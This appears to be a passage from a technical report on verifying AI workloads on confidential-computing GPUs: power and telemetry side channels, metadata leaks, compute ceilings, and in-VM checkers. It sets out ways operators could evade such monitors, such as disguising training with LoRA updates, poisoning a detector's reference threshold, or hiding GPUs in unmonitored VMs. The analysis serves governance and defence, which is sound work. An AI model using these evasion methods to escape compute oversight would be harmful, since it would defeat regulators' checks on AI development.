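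The developer mode described earlier gives profilers access to the counters again, as a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* confirms. However, customers who agreed to use it would lose the assurance they chose confidential mode for.

Rahman and Tajdari used much simpler readings. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, reports nine of them: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the cores and the memory are, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. NVIDIA's guide does not list NVML among the unsupported features, so the readings may well be available in confidential mode. However, the driver that supplies them runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and a customer who wanted to cheat could make it return false values. NVIDIA tells operators not to install the driver on the host, since a GPU controlled by the host's driver cannot be passed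 to a virtual machine.

When the suspect controls the software, Rahman and Tajdari want the counters read in a tamper-resistant way, the readings signed, and the monitoring program started through secure boot. On a confidential GPU, even a cloud tenant has that control. An operator might obtain similar readings through the server's management controller, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test this.

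### Metadata that leaks

Gu and colleagues found several places where the H100 reveals more than it should. The register window is almost closed, and only the 1,042 fields from the earlier scan still return values. The window still exposes a pointer that advances whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. The host could use it to count a customer's faults, but faults are rare and the count would reveal little about the job.

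The messages between the customer's driver and the GSP, the unit that manages the GPU, leak more. The driver places each command in a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the body but leaves the message header in plaintext, along with the queue's own header and a table of the addresses where all the messages sit. Someone on the host could find them as follows:

1. The table's first entry contains the table's own address, and the table begins at the start of a 4,096-byte page of memory. The observer checks the start of every page until it finds one that contains its own address.
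2. The second entry leads to the queue's header, which gives the positions of the next message to read and the next to write.
3. Those positions, looked up in the table, lead to the current message. Its header gives a sequence number and the number of queue slots that the message fills.

Gu and colleagues say that when a message fills more than one slot, the number of slots is enough to infer the command type with high accuracy.

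They also timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine, 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the request took most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer timing the requests could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but probably could not learn much more.

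A complete record of these messages would not identify a job, because they deal with the GPU's resources and the CUDA driver launches GPU kernels by another route. The plaintext commands that erase GPU memory might be slightly more useful. The driver splits a large erasure into chunks and the GPU signals after each one, so an observer could probably estimate how much memory a job had been using.

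NVIDIA may fix all of these faults. Gu and colleagues reported them to its security team and recommended encrypting the headers and either making the response time constant or adding noise to it. NVIDIA has a good reason to act, because a host that changes the positions in a queue's header might make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. Gu and colleagues also suggest that the erase commands may eventually be encrypted with a key that exists for them but is not yet used. An inspector that relied on a leak could lose its evidence in the next driver update. Until then, it would have an interest in keeping the fault unfixed, which would let every dishonest host exploit it too. A customer could also mislead the inspector, because the customer's driver writes the command headers.

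### Recognising training from power and telemetry

Power is a better basis because a chip cannot compute without drawing current. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari and several other researchers tried to recognise AI training from power signals and then to disguise it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe on the same model of GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole site.

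| Study | Evidence | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVML readings, once a second; 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% on the hardest disguises, if the classifier had no examples of them |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
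| Kimpson | Current into one H200; 23.4 hours | 100% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a site | At least 96% of five-minute windows flagged | Best disguise hides 73% of windows; 87% of such runs caught within a day |

None of these experiments appears to have used confidential mode. In confidential mode, the cores still work on plaintext, so the power pattern of the computation probably changes little. But the mode slows transfers between CPU and GPU, which could alter a job's timing and PCIe traffic. An inspector would have to repeat the measurements on confidential GPUs before trusting a classifier (a program that sorts recordings into categories) there. None of the experiments used traffic between servers either, so there is no comparable evidence for network patterns.

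Training is recognisable because it includes steps that inference does not. Both run data forward through the model, but training then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update to make those changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update stands out most. The current dips briefly during the update, probably because it spends its time waiting for memory.

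The disguise that worked best against them shortens this dip. It mixes ordinary inference with updates from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A classifier given examples of the other three disguises caught this one 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks only for the dip, which raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

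Rahman and Tajdari gave their attacker more help. In the last of five rounds, the attacker had a copy of the classifier, trained while the classifier estimated the probability of training at below 0.30, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such tactics evaded that version of the classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers added examples of these tactics, the classifier caught them every time, but it caught similar tactics not among the examples only 43–87% of the time. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6% caught.

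False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If that rate applies to every 30-second window, a GPU that runs permitted work all day would trigger about 88 false alarms. An inspector could not refuse jobs on that evidence, but it could use repeated alarms to decide where to look more closely.

#### Comparing a job with its declaration

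Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the current while the operator runs only the work it has declared, then fits a model that scores how unusual each later window looks. The threshold is the score that 95% of windows from separate recordings of declared work stay below. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

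The threshold is also the weak point, because if training makes up 5% of the recordings that set it, the threshold rises to the level of the training itself. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to 340 windows of declared work, just over 5%. The monitor then caught none of the training that ran alongside inference at full speed, and it raised no alarms on declared work that would have revealed the problem. Testing on undisguised training did not expose the fault either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of that training.

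Confidential mode makes this attack easier. The inspector cannot see what the customer runs during the reference recordings, so the customer could mix in some training. To prevent this, the inspector would have to make the recordings with software it runs itself, or get other proof of what was running. Both probes were attached to the H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own supply cable. A GPU mounted on a shared board would need a different measuring point.

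#### A meter for the whole site

Large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second, in which thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results. Power drops during the exchange, so the site's consumption oscillates. The frequency drifts as GPUs slow down or warm up, which defeats a test for one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues instead divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, and in each frame measure how far the power at each frequency stands out from the typical level. They then look for the path through the frames with the highest score:

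score = (total prominence along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) / number of frames

A training run forms a bright line that moves slowly, so a smooth path can follow it and score well. Inference fluctuates at many frequencies, and no smooth path can follow those fluctuations for long. The meter has to take at least about two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

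Of the eight simulated disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid most windows. It does not slow the GPUs, but the model learns less from each batch of data. In a small training test, the version that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The simulation did not include batteries, which an operator could also install to absorb the oscillation.

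The method detects a regular cycle, so other regular work can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues give large batches of offline inference and servers that only process prompts as examples. Their simulated site also devotes 90% of its AI power to one job. A cloud site with many customers of similar size would be harder to interpret, and the meter readings would not show which customer was training.

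### Bounding the amount of computation

Counting GPUs and hours gives a result that does not depend on recognising the work. A GPU cannot exceed its peak speed, so the product of three numbers is a ceiling on what a job can have done:

maximum operations = GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second

Suppose a rule covers training runs of 10^25 operations or more, and a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. The peak speed of the H100 in its eight-GPU servers is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 30 days is 2,592,000 seconds:

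1,000 × 2,592,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 5.1 × 10^24

A job that ran for a month on fewer than about 1,950 GPUs cannot have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations, whatever the customer ran. On 2,000 GPUs, the job could have performed at most about 1.03 × 10^25 operations, so it could have exceeded the threshold. This doesn't prove a violation, because the GPUs would have had to run at more than 97% of their peak for the whole month, and real training falls well short of that.

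The answer depends on what counts as an operation. The H100's peak with 16-bit numbers is half its 8-bit peak, so 2,000 GPUs could do at most 5.1 × 10^24 operations. NVIDIA advertises twice the 8-bit speed for models in which half the weights are zero, because the chip skips those multiplications. If the rule counted skipped multiplications, the ceiling for 1,000 GPUs would double to just above the threshold. The inspector cannot see which kind of number a confidential job uses, so it has to assume the fastest kind that the rule counts.

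Work done elsewhere is harder to deal with. Three clusters of 1,000 H100s could each stay below the threshold for a month and together perform up to 1.5 × 10^25 operations on one model. A customer could also continue training the same model in a second month. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that regulators can detect runs split across providers, but the argument assumes that each provider can tell training from other work, which is harder when the customer supplies the readings. A safer rule would add up all the GPU time of a customer and its affiliates. That would put many ordinary customers over the threshold, and the inspector would need to know who is affiliated with whom.

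Power readings can lower the upper limit on operations. If a meter showed that the 2,000 GPUs had been idle for one day, they could have performed at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations in the remaining 29 days, just under the threshold. Lowering the limit further requires converting energy into operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper bound on the hidden computation that a power record allows, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that total energy only weakly limits computation when an operator is trying to cheat. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An inspector could use that ratio only if it knew how much text a job had processed, which the encryption also hides.

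### Rules that outside evidence can and cannot support

This evidence is best suited to enforcing limits on a job's size and duration, which an operator can set before the job starts. For example, the operator could refuse to assign a customer more than 1,900 H100s and stop the virtual machines after 30 days. A cloud operator can do this without any keys or changes to the GPU, but enforcing the limits in a developer's own cluster requires a trustworthy count of the chips, including any the developer has not declared.

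Power signatures are less suited to enforcing a ban on training that still allows inference. A job must run before it produces a signature, so the check can stop a job or prompt an investigation but cannot approve one in advance. The best results also come from simulations or tests on one GPU, and a determined customer can run a job more slowly to lower the chance of detection.

An inspector cannot use outside evidence alone to check jobs against a list of approved programs. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked on models that were not among its examples because it relies on features that training runs have in common. Those features are little help in identifying which model is training. A customer could fine-tune the same model with the same program, once on permitted data and once on forbidden data, and the two jobs should occupy the same GPUs for the same time and draw nearly the same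 power. To tell them apart, an inspector needs access to the content or evidence from something that has had access to it.

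## Deciding whether the inspector needs the customer's keys

A rule about what a job contains needs a witness that has seen the contents. The obvious witness is the inspector itself, but there is a short argument that an inspector who reads jobs must enter the customer's trust boundary:

1. In confidential mode, a job's commands, code and data cross the PCIe link as ciphertext. Only the customer's virtual machine and the GPU hold the session keys.
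2. A device on the link without those keys can count, delay or drop traffic. It cannot read a command, and the GPU should reject any command that it changes.
3. To read the job, the inspector must obtain the keys, run a device that the customer's driver accepts as the far end of its encrypted session, or put a check where the job is in plaintext, inside the virtual machine or the GPU.
4. From any of these positions the inspector can read the job, which puts it inside the trust boundary.

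The last step is true by definition, but it matters in practice. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, counts as trusted every component whose bugs could compromise the system's security. An honest inspector with a buggy device would therefore still endanger the customer. ANSSI also warns that when a cloud provider's own services process a user's data, the user has to trust the provider's entire environment. The same should apply to an inspector. If its device checks the job on the spot and outputs one word, the customer has to trust one more device, but if the device forwards plaintext to a regulator's servers, the customer also has to trust those servers and the people who run them.

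### Ways around reading the job

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes that the inspector has to read the job on its way to the GPU. The customer could instead hand over a copy of its program in advance and keep the keys. The inspector could review the copy but could not match it to the traffic on the link, because the same program produces different ciphertext in every session, so a dishonest customer could submit one program and run another.

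A zero-knowledge proof would close that gap. It uses cryptography to prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data, for example that a particular model produced a given output. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude, so they are of little use for large jobs.

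The customer could also disclose the keys later. Petrie and Aarne suggest logs that stay with the developer unless there is an incident, or that reach the regulator after a delay, when the secrets in them have lost some of their value. A similar scheme could work on an encrypted link. A device without keys would store hashes of random stretches of ciphertext, and the customer would have to keep those stretches and their keys and hand over both in an audit. The hashes would show whether the ciphertext was the original, and a made-up key would normally fail the check against the authentication tags. This scheme could catch a forbidden job but not stop it from starting. An audit would also reveal the customer's data along with its code, because the same keys probably protect both.

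### Reading, altering and refusing

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes two ways the owner of a computer can abuse a customer. It calls them violations of privacy, where the owner looks at the customer's data, and of veracity, where the owner runs something other than what the customer asked for and returns false results. Confidential computing defends against both, but it does not prevent the owner from refusing to run the job. An admission processor could have any of these three powers, and the argument above applies to only two of them.

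| Power | What it takes on a confidential GPU | Does the host already have it? | Does it put the inspector inside the trust boundary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Session keys, or a place where the job is in plaintext | No | Yes |
| Altering | Session keys, or control of the software or firmware that handles the job | No | Yes |
| Refusing | Control of the GPU's power, its link or its assignment to a virtual machine | Yes | No |

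On an H100, it is hard to let an inspector read traffic without also letting it alter the traffic. AES-GCM uses the same session key to decrypt a message and to compute its authentication tag, so anyone who can decrypt the traffic can also forge it. A passive tap that received only a copy of the traffic could not change it, but the operator could give a leaked key to a device that can. A customer who worries about subtle sabotage therefore has to treat an inspector that holds the key as a possible saboteur.

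Refusing is different because, as Gu and colleagues note, the customer never had protection against it. So in a cloud, a gate that can only refuse gives the inspector a power the provider already has. A developer with its own cluster has no provider above it, so the gate is a new threat, but to the developer's schedule rather than its secrets.

A gate without keys can only act on whole sessions, because dropping a single transfer would probably stop the channel. It would be cleaner to keep the GPU away from the virtual machine until the evidence arrives, and to cut the link if the evidence lapses. If that happened during a job, the customer would lose all work since the last saved checkpoint. Petrie and Aarne describe a slower version, in which firmware stops the chip unless it periodically receives a new licence. A regulator issues the licence only after auditors have seen evidence about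 earlier use.

#### What the gate has to rely on

The evidence must be recent, concern this GPU and this session, and come from something the customer cannot falsify. The supply current that Kimpson recorded largely meets these conditions, but it cannot show whether a job complies with a rule about content. For that, the gate needs a signed statement from a component that has handled the job in plaintext.

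Some component inside the trust boundary has to read the job, but it need not be the inspector. It could be NVIDIA's firmware, which the customer already relies on, or software that the customer has examined line by line. The inspector would then learn only what the component's statement contains.

Gloria Z argues that an auditor can request an attestation report and review the virtual machine's code without seeing any user's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical options for regulators, repeats a more sceptical assessment that a workload cannot yet be verified in detail without observing the customer's code or data, although confidential computing is approaching that capability.

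Signed statements also need a gate. Petrie and Aarne point out that confidential computing makes records of a job harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software elsewhere and keeping quiet about it. Gloria Z describes the same gap: an auditor checks one virtual machine while the host starts a second one without any monitoring. In her rough example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second, and it diverts 1% of them:

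100 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 operations ÷ 10^17 per second = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A proposed treaty from the same institute sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations, which would take about four months to reach if one GPU in every hundred were hidden. A gate on every GPU that refuses access by default would close this gap, because the second virtual machine would have to present its own evidence to use a GPU. The gate would not help with GPUs the inspector doesn't know about.

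### Protection from the operator, assurance about the customer

The designers of confidential computing meant it to protect the user, but under a governance rule the user is the suspect. NVIDIA's first white paper on the feature, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), gives its purpose as keeping a system's owners and operators away from the user's software and data.

The customer trusts the virtual machine, but the inspector has to treat it as a suspect. Gu and colleagues describe it as having full privileges to configure the GPU, which is why a break-in there would undermine everything else. The control that the customer wants therefore puts the inspector's suspect in charge of the driver, the session keys and the software that requests the attestation report. Attestation lets the customer check whether the machine is genuine, but the inspector needs to know what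 the customer is doing with a genuine machine.

The two parties therefore trust different components, and the differences depend on the setting:

| Component | Cloud tenant | Developer with its own cluster | Rival states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Customer distrusts it; inspector can usually rely on it | Customer runs it; inspector distrusts it | Inspected state controls it; inspector distrusts it |
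| Software in the virtual machine | Customer relies on it; inspector distrusts it | Customer relies on it; inspector distrusts it | Inspected state relies on it; inspector distrusts it |
| GPU and its signed firmware | Both rely on NVIDIA | Both rely on NVIDIA, but the developer can tamper with the chip | Either side may distrust the manufacturer |

Renting to a cloud tenant is the closest setting to what confidential GPUs were built for. If the provider held the keys, the tenant would lose the protection it had paid for. The tenant would more easily accept a regulator's device that the provider could not open, though the tenant would still have to trust the regulator with its commercial secrets. If the regulator leaked them, the tenant could take its complaint to court.

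**Developer with its own cluster.** Protecting the customer from the provider matters little here because they are the same firm. Under the usual guarantee, as *Double Blind Evals* describes it, the provider and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to betray the customer. An inspector would like a similar guarantee that no single party can deceive it, but in this case only the manufacturer is independent of the developer.

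That firm also has physical access to the hardware. ANSSI lists four kinds of attacker: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Hardware vendors explicitly exclude the last two from their threat models. This exclusion matters less for an inspector watching a cloud tenant, because a customer normally has no motive to break into the hardware that protects it. A developer that wanted to cheat would have both the motive and the facilities to do so. If it extracted the key that signs a GPU's attestation reports, it could produce reports for software that never ran.

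Petrie and Aarne think software backed by this kind of hardware may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a firm would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the check. It would also be useful between states while better hardware is being developed, but probably not against a sophisticated state with unrestricted access to the chips.

**Rival states.** Gloria Z contrasts the usual adversary, a service provider that wants to cut corners, with a state that wants to train models in secret and may be both customer and operator while also influencing the manufacturer. She doubts that the parties could rely only on vendors based in one country, because anyone who can certify a chip's key can make valid reports without the chip. It is hardly conceivable that rival states would give each other session keys, which would expose model weights and training data. A gate that only refuses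 work would protect those secrets, but it would let one state shut off the other's computing. Whether that is easier to accept is a political question that depends on who else must agree to a shutdown.

### Switching confidential mode off

The simplest way to deal with the encryption is to forbid it. A rule could require confidential mode to be off for every job it covers, such as training runs above a certain size. A device on the link could then read commands and code, as on an ordinary server, and the inspector would not need anyone's keys. The inspector would still face the difficulties of inspecting ordinary servers, such as undocumented commands and kernels uploaded long before the launch.

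#### Who sets the mode

The operator usually has the most control. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* assigns the choice of hardware and the server's firmware settings to the operator's IT administrators. For clusters that run on Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* lets the cluster administrator set one mode for the whole cluster and a different one for a single server. The default mode is "on", so a cluster left at the default would break the rule. The administrator has to clear any running jobs before changing the mode.

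A cloud customer may also help decide whether a GPU runs in confidential mode. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, the customer chooses a machine type that supports the mode, creates a confidential virtual machine, and enables the mode on the attached GPU. A provider could enforce the rule by not offering those machine types for covered jobs. But it would first have to know which jobs are covered, and a customer might not declare its job. The size limits from the previous section would help with this problem.

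#### How an inspector would know

NVIDIA's cluster software publishes each server's confidential-computing mode as a label, which is of little use to an inspector unless the operator is independent of the customer. Google Cloud's instructions have the customer check the mode by running a command inside the virtual machine, so a dishonest customer could fake the result. A signed attestation report would be better evidence, but NVIDIA describes the "off" setting as one in which no confidential-computing features are active, so a GPU may be unable to sign a report proving it is in that state.

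The traffic itself is better evidence. An admission processor on the link can refuse anything it cannot decode as commands, so the inspector does not have to rely on the operator's claim about the mode. A second test could use the register window from Gu and colleagues' scan, where 80.25% of reads returned error codes with the mode off and 0.19% with it on. A device the inspector controls could repeat a small sample of those reads, as long as the operator could not intercept them and return false answers.

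A customer could still add its own encryption. Petrie and Aarne mention that GPU kernels could encrypt and decrypt the data, and they roughly estimate that doing this for all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% of its computing power. The decryption kernel would have to arrive in plaintext, so an inspector with a list of approved kernels could refuse it. An inspector that looked only for suspicious kernels might let it through, because ordinary software has legitimate reasons to decrypt data. A rule about the training data would also need to forbid this extra encryption.

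#### What customers lose

With the mode off, the operator's administrators can read the GPU's memory, including the model. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed deep-learning models by spying on memory and PCIe traffic. Some customers' projects also depend on the mode. Nertney presents it as a way for organisations to pool data that privacy law or competition would otherwise stop them from sharing. A hospital that joined such a project because it was promised encryption might have to leave if the mode were turned off.

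ANSSI does not consider confidential computing secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advises customers who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware. By that assessment, the loss looks smaller for these customers, because the protection they would give up was already inadequate. Customers who worry more about a curious employee or another tenant on the same server would lose protection that works reasonably well.

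Switching the mode off also exposes the job to more parties than sharing the keys would. Sharing the keys adds only the inspector to the trust boundary, whereas switching the mode off also adds the host, its administrators and anyone who gains access to the link. A cloud tenant therefore gives up less by sharing the keys, provided that the inspector keeps them from the provider.

For a developer with its own cluster, the order may be reversed. The administrators are its own employees, and the limits of confidential mode, such as the ban on direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, affect large training runs most. Many such runs would lose little under the rule today except a defence against theft by insiders. That will change if rack-scale systems such as Vera Rubin deliver encryption at nearly full speed, because developers worried about theft will have good reason to leave it on.

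### The same problem in the flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne ran into this conflict in their proposal. One of their retrofit options is a guarantee processor that plugs into a spare PCIe slot and reads the GPU's memory directly, using a feature that NVIDIA offers to other companies' devices. Confidential mode blocks this access. In a footnote, they suggest that NVIDIA may have to lift the block anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

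If NVIDIA did, the guarantee processor would be reading the job from inside the boundary. The GPU would have to recognise it as a trusted device and release plaintext to it, and the customer would have to accept that. The inspector also has a reason to be cautious, according to the same footnote, because the device's reads pass through other components and a sophisticated owner might be able to intercept them and return false data.

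Their preferred design, the interlock on the chip's only data path, avoids the conflict by controlling the keys. When a cluster starts up, each guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys of the devices that may receive its data, and sends it to them. This makes the guarantee processor an endpoint of the encrypted channel, one of the positions in step 3 of the argument, so it can read everything sent over the channel. Because it controls the key exchange, it can also identify which chips belong to the cluster.

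The flexHEG design therefore accepts that the inspector becomes part of the trust boundary, and tries to make it trustworthy through open designs and local checks. Even a trustworthy device, if retrofitted to an H100 in confidential mode, would have neither the keys nor support from the GPU.

There are four ways to check a job without switching off confidential mode. Software inside the customer's virtual machine could check the job in plaintext before the driver encrypts it. A relay could decrypt the traffic on the link if the customer accepted it as an endpoint or shared the keys. NVIDIA could build the check into the GPU's firmware. Finally, a gate outside could admit jobs without holding any keys, relying on signed evidence from one of the components inside.

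## Running the check inside the customer's virtual machine

A job is in plaintext inside the customer's virtual machine before any of it reaches the GPU. A checker placed there can read the program, the model and the data without holding any session keys. The checker is part of the image from which the virtual machine boots, so its hash goes into the measurement of that image, and a gate outside can refuse a GPU to any machine whose attestation report shows a different one. A job would go roughly as follows:

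1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that contains the inspector's checker along with the customer's software.
2. The customer sends its program, model and data into the machine over an encrypted connection.
3. The checker compares them with the rule, for example by hashing each GPU kernel and looking it up in a list of approved ones.
4. The checker sends the gate a verdict and nothing else, although a dishonest checker could use even one word to signal a secret.
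5. If the verdict is "admit", the gate releases the GPU, and the driver encrypts the job and runs it as usual.

The checker can hash the training files, so unlike a power meter, it can distinguish two fine-tuning jobs that differ only in their data.

However, Gloria Z warns that a badly specified hashing scheme could give two quite different models the same hash. This could happen if the scheme doesn't fix the order of the model's values, or if it hashes the model before the software converts the values to the lower precision at which they will run. GPU kernels raise a similar problem, because many programs carry them in PTX, an intermediate form that NVIDIA's driver compiles into machine code inside the virtual machine. A list of approved PTX code is therefore reliable only if the compiler is too, so the compiler also has to be in the measured image.

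### Keeping the checker in place

A customer normally has full control of its virtual machine, so it could delete the checker, or leave it running and show it the wrong job. To show it the wrong job, the customer could replace a software library, as Gu and colleagues did to record CUDA's encryption calls. The replacement would give the checker a harmless program to read while the real one went to the GPU.

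Companies that sell private AI services face much the same problem, because they want to convince users that nobody has altered the software. Gloria Z collects the precautions in their designs. The image should contain an operating-system kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no shell, remote login or package manager. Ideally it would omit the kernel too, since a kernel bug could undo the other precautions, but the GPU driver needs one. Outsiders should also be able to build an identical image from published source code, because otherwise they cannot learn what the software does from a matching hash.

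The measurement has to cover every setting that affects the outcome, including feature flags, environment variables and launch options. Otherwise, a customer could use an unmeasured option to turn the checker off and still produce a report that shows nothing wrong. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized unmeasured settings of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design.

The launch measurement of the image also does not cover later changes, so someone who takes over the operating-system kernel after boot can swap libraries or edit files without changing it. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in confidential virtual machines, narrows the gap by committing to a configuration file at launch. A small boot program runs first, enforces that file, fetches the GPU's attestation report and adds the results to the report that the CPU signs. A later break-in would still go undetected.

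Under these precautions, the customer cannot log in to its machine, install a package or change an option without producing a new measurement. A company that serves one model for weeks could probably accept this, but a research team that edits its training code several times a day could not, unless the inspector approved every edit or the customer's changeable software ran with fewer privileges than the checker.

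### A layer above the customer's operating system

CPU makers already offer ways to divide a confidential virtual machine. AMD's version has privilege levels, numbered from zero. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hardware tags each page of memory with the levels that may use it. A small monitor runs at level 0 and the customer's Linux at level 1, so the monitor can intercept what Linux does, and Linux cannot alter the monitor. Intel's version, TD partitioning, puts a small hypervisor inside the confidential virtual machine and runs the customer's operating system in a nested virtual machine beneath it.

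In either case the inspector's checker could run in the upper layer and leave the customer free to administer its own Linux below. To control the GPU from there, the upper layer would have to own three things:

- the GPU's register window, because a customer who could reset the GPU could open a new session without the checker;
- the session with the GPU, and with it the keys;
- the decision about which memory is shared, because a confidential GPU fetches its work from staging buffers in shared memory.

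The simplest way to get all of these is to move NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver into the upper layer, but that would put a very large program in the most sensitive position. Mai and colleagues counted about 608,000 lines in the essential parts of the Linux driver for one AMD GPU. A flaw anywhere in such a driver could expose the customer's job or let the customer defeat the check. A smaller design would move only the key exchange and key storage into the upper layer, but somebody would have to rewrite NVIDIA's open-source driver to separate these parts from the rest.

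*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) also explains that some cloud providers already run their own software, called a paravisor, in the upper layer. It handles tasks such as firewall management and moving a running machine to another server. In those clouds the provider controls the AMD privilege levels, so a tenant cannot install its own monitor without the provider's help. The provider may also have to change its hypervisor to support switching between the layers. A regulator is better placed than a tenant because it could require providers to include an approved checker in the paravisor. The tenant would then have to trust the checker as well as the provider's paravisor, which can already reach the tenant's memory.

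### When the keys leave the operating system

The CUDA driver launches the customer's GPU kernels from inside the customer's own program, so controlling the kernel-mode driver is not enough to inspect them. Gu and colleagues found that the CUDA driver calls the kernel-mode driver mainly when it starts up, when it creates channels and collects its keys, and when it frees memory. A check in the operating system's kernel would therefore detect a program collecting its keys but might miss everything the program launched afterward.

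An inspector could close this gap by keeping the keys from the customer's program. The kernel-mode driver would give them only to a protected process running NVIDIA's CUDA driver. The customer's program would send its CUDA calls to that process, where the checker would read each call in plaintext before the CUDA driver acted on it. This would not require modifying the closed-source CUDA driver, but every call would have to cross between processes, which would slow programs that make many small calls.

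The checker could also take control of the queues. The customer's program would keep its keys but lose direct access to the staging buffer and the doorbell, so each submission would pass control to the checker, much as Yan and colleagues' watchpoint did on the A40. The checker could decrypt the submission because the kernel-mode driver holds the same keys. It would then copy the ciphertext to memory that the customer could not change, and ring the doorbell itself. Without the copy, the customer could replace an approved command before the GPU fetched it.

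Checking the queues requires no change to the CUDA driver, but the checker must be able to parse what it decrypts. NVIDIA would have to give the inspector the undocumented launch format, and do so again whenever a new driver changed it.

The inspector does not need to watch launches if the machine can run only software that the inspector has approved in advance, including the CUDA driver. The handover of keys then no longer matters, because an approved program receives them. This is the locked image described above, and it has the same drawback for customers who change their code often.

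### Honeycomb: checking GPU programs as they load

Honeycomb is a working example of a monitor that controls the queues, though on a different maker's GPU. Mai and colleagues built it for the AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card without a confidential mode of its own. Each application runs in a confidential virtual machine under a monitor at AMD's level 0. Only the monitor can write to the GPU's command queue, so the application has to ask it for every launch:

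1. The application asks to load a file of GPU kernels, and the request passes control to the monitor.
2. A validator analyses each kernel's machine code and works out which memory addresses it could read or write.
3. If every access stays within the permitted areas, the monitor copies the kernel into memory that the application cannot change.
4. At each launch, the monitor checks the kernel's actual arguments against the conditions that the analysis assumed, then puts the launch in the queue.

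A kernel that fills a block of memory with one value shows how the analysis works. It runs as 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number:

address = base + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number)

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes above the base. The validator can prove that the kernel is safe if the base is at least 131,072 bytes below the top of the permitted area. The base is not available when the validator analyzes the code, so the monitor checks that one value at launch.

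The method works well for AI because matrix multiplication reads memory in regular patterns. When a kernel reads an address from memory and then writes to it, the method fails and the developer must add a check inside the kernel. The inference programs for the language model BERT and the image model ResNet18 needed no such checks. A program that fine-tuned a small GPT model needed 44, mostly in sorting routines that take up less than 0.02% of its running time. Mai and colleagues kept the validator simple, at about 12,000 lines, because everyone who relies on the system has to trust it.

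The driver is trusted less, so it runs in a separate virtual machine while a second monitor watches its traffic with the GPU. AMD publishes no specification of how the GPU should start up, so Mai and colleagues modeled the permitted steps by recording a normal start and studying the driver's source code. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed. An inspector could study NVIDIA's open driver in a similar way, but in NVIDIA's design the driver derives the keys, and the inspector could not hand those to an untrusted driver.

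Honeycomb's costs vary a lot between programs. Across 23 applications, running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on ordinary Linux, with the shorter times due to a simpler driver. BERT ran 2% slower, and the GPT fine-tuning showed no measurable slowdown. Validating all the kernels for that job took 162 milliseconds, once. Each launch has a cost too, since launching an empty kernel took 25.06 microseconds on Honeycomb and 13.15 on Linux. A program that launched 10,000 short kernels a second could lose up to 0.12 seconds of every second:

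10,000 × (25.06 − 13.15) microseconds ≈ 119 milliseconds

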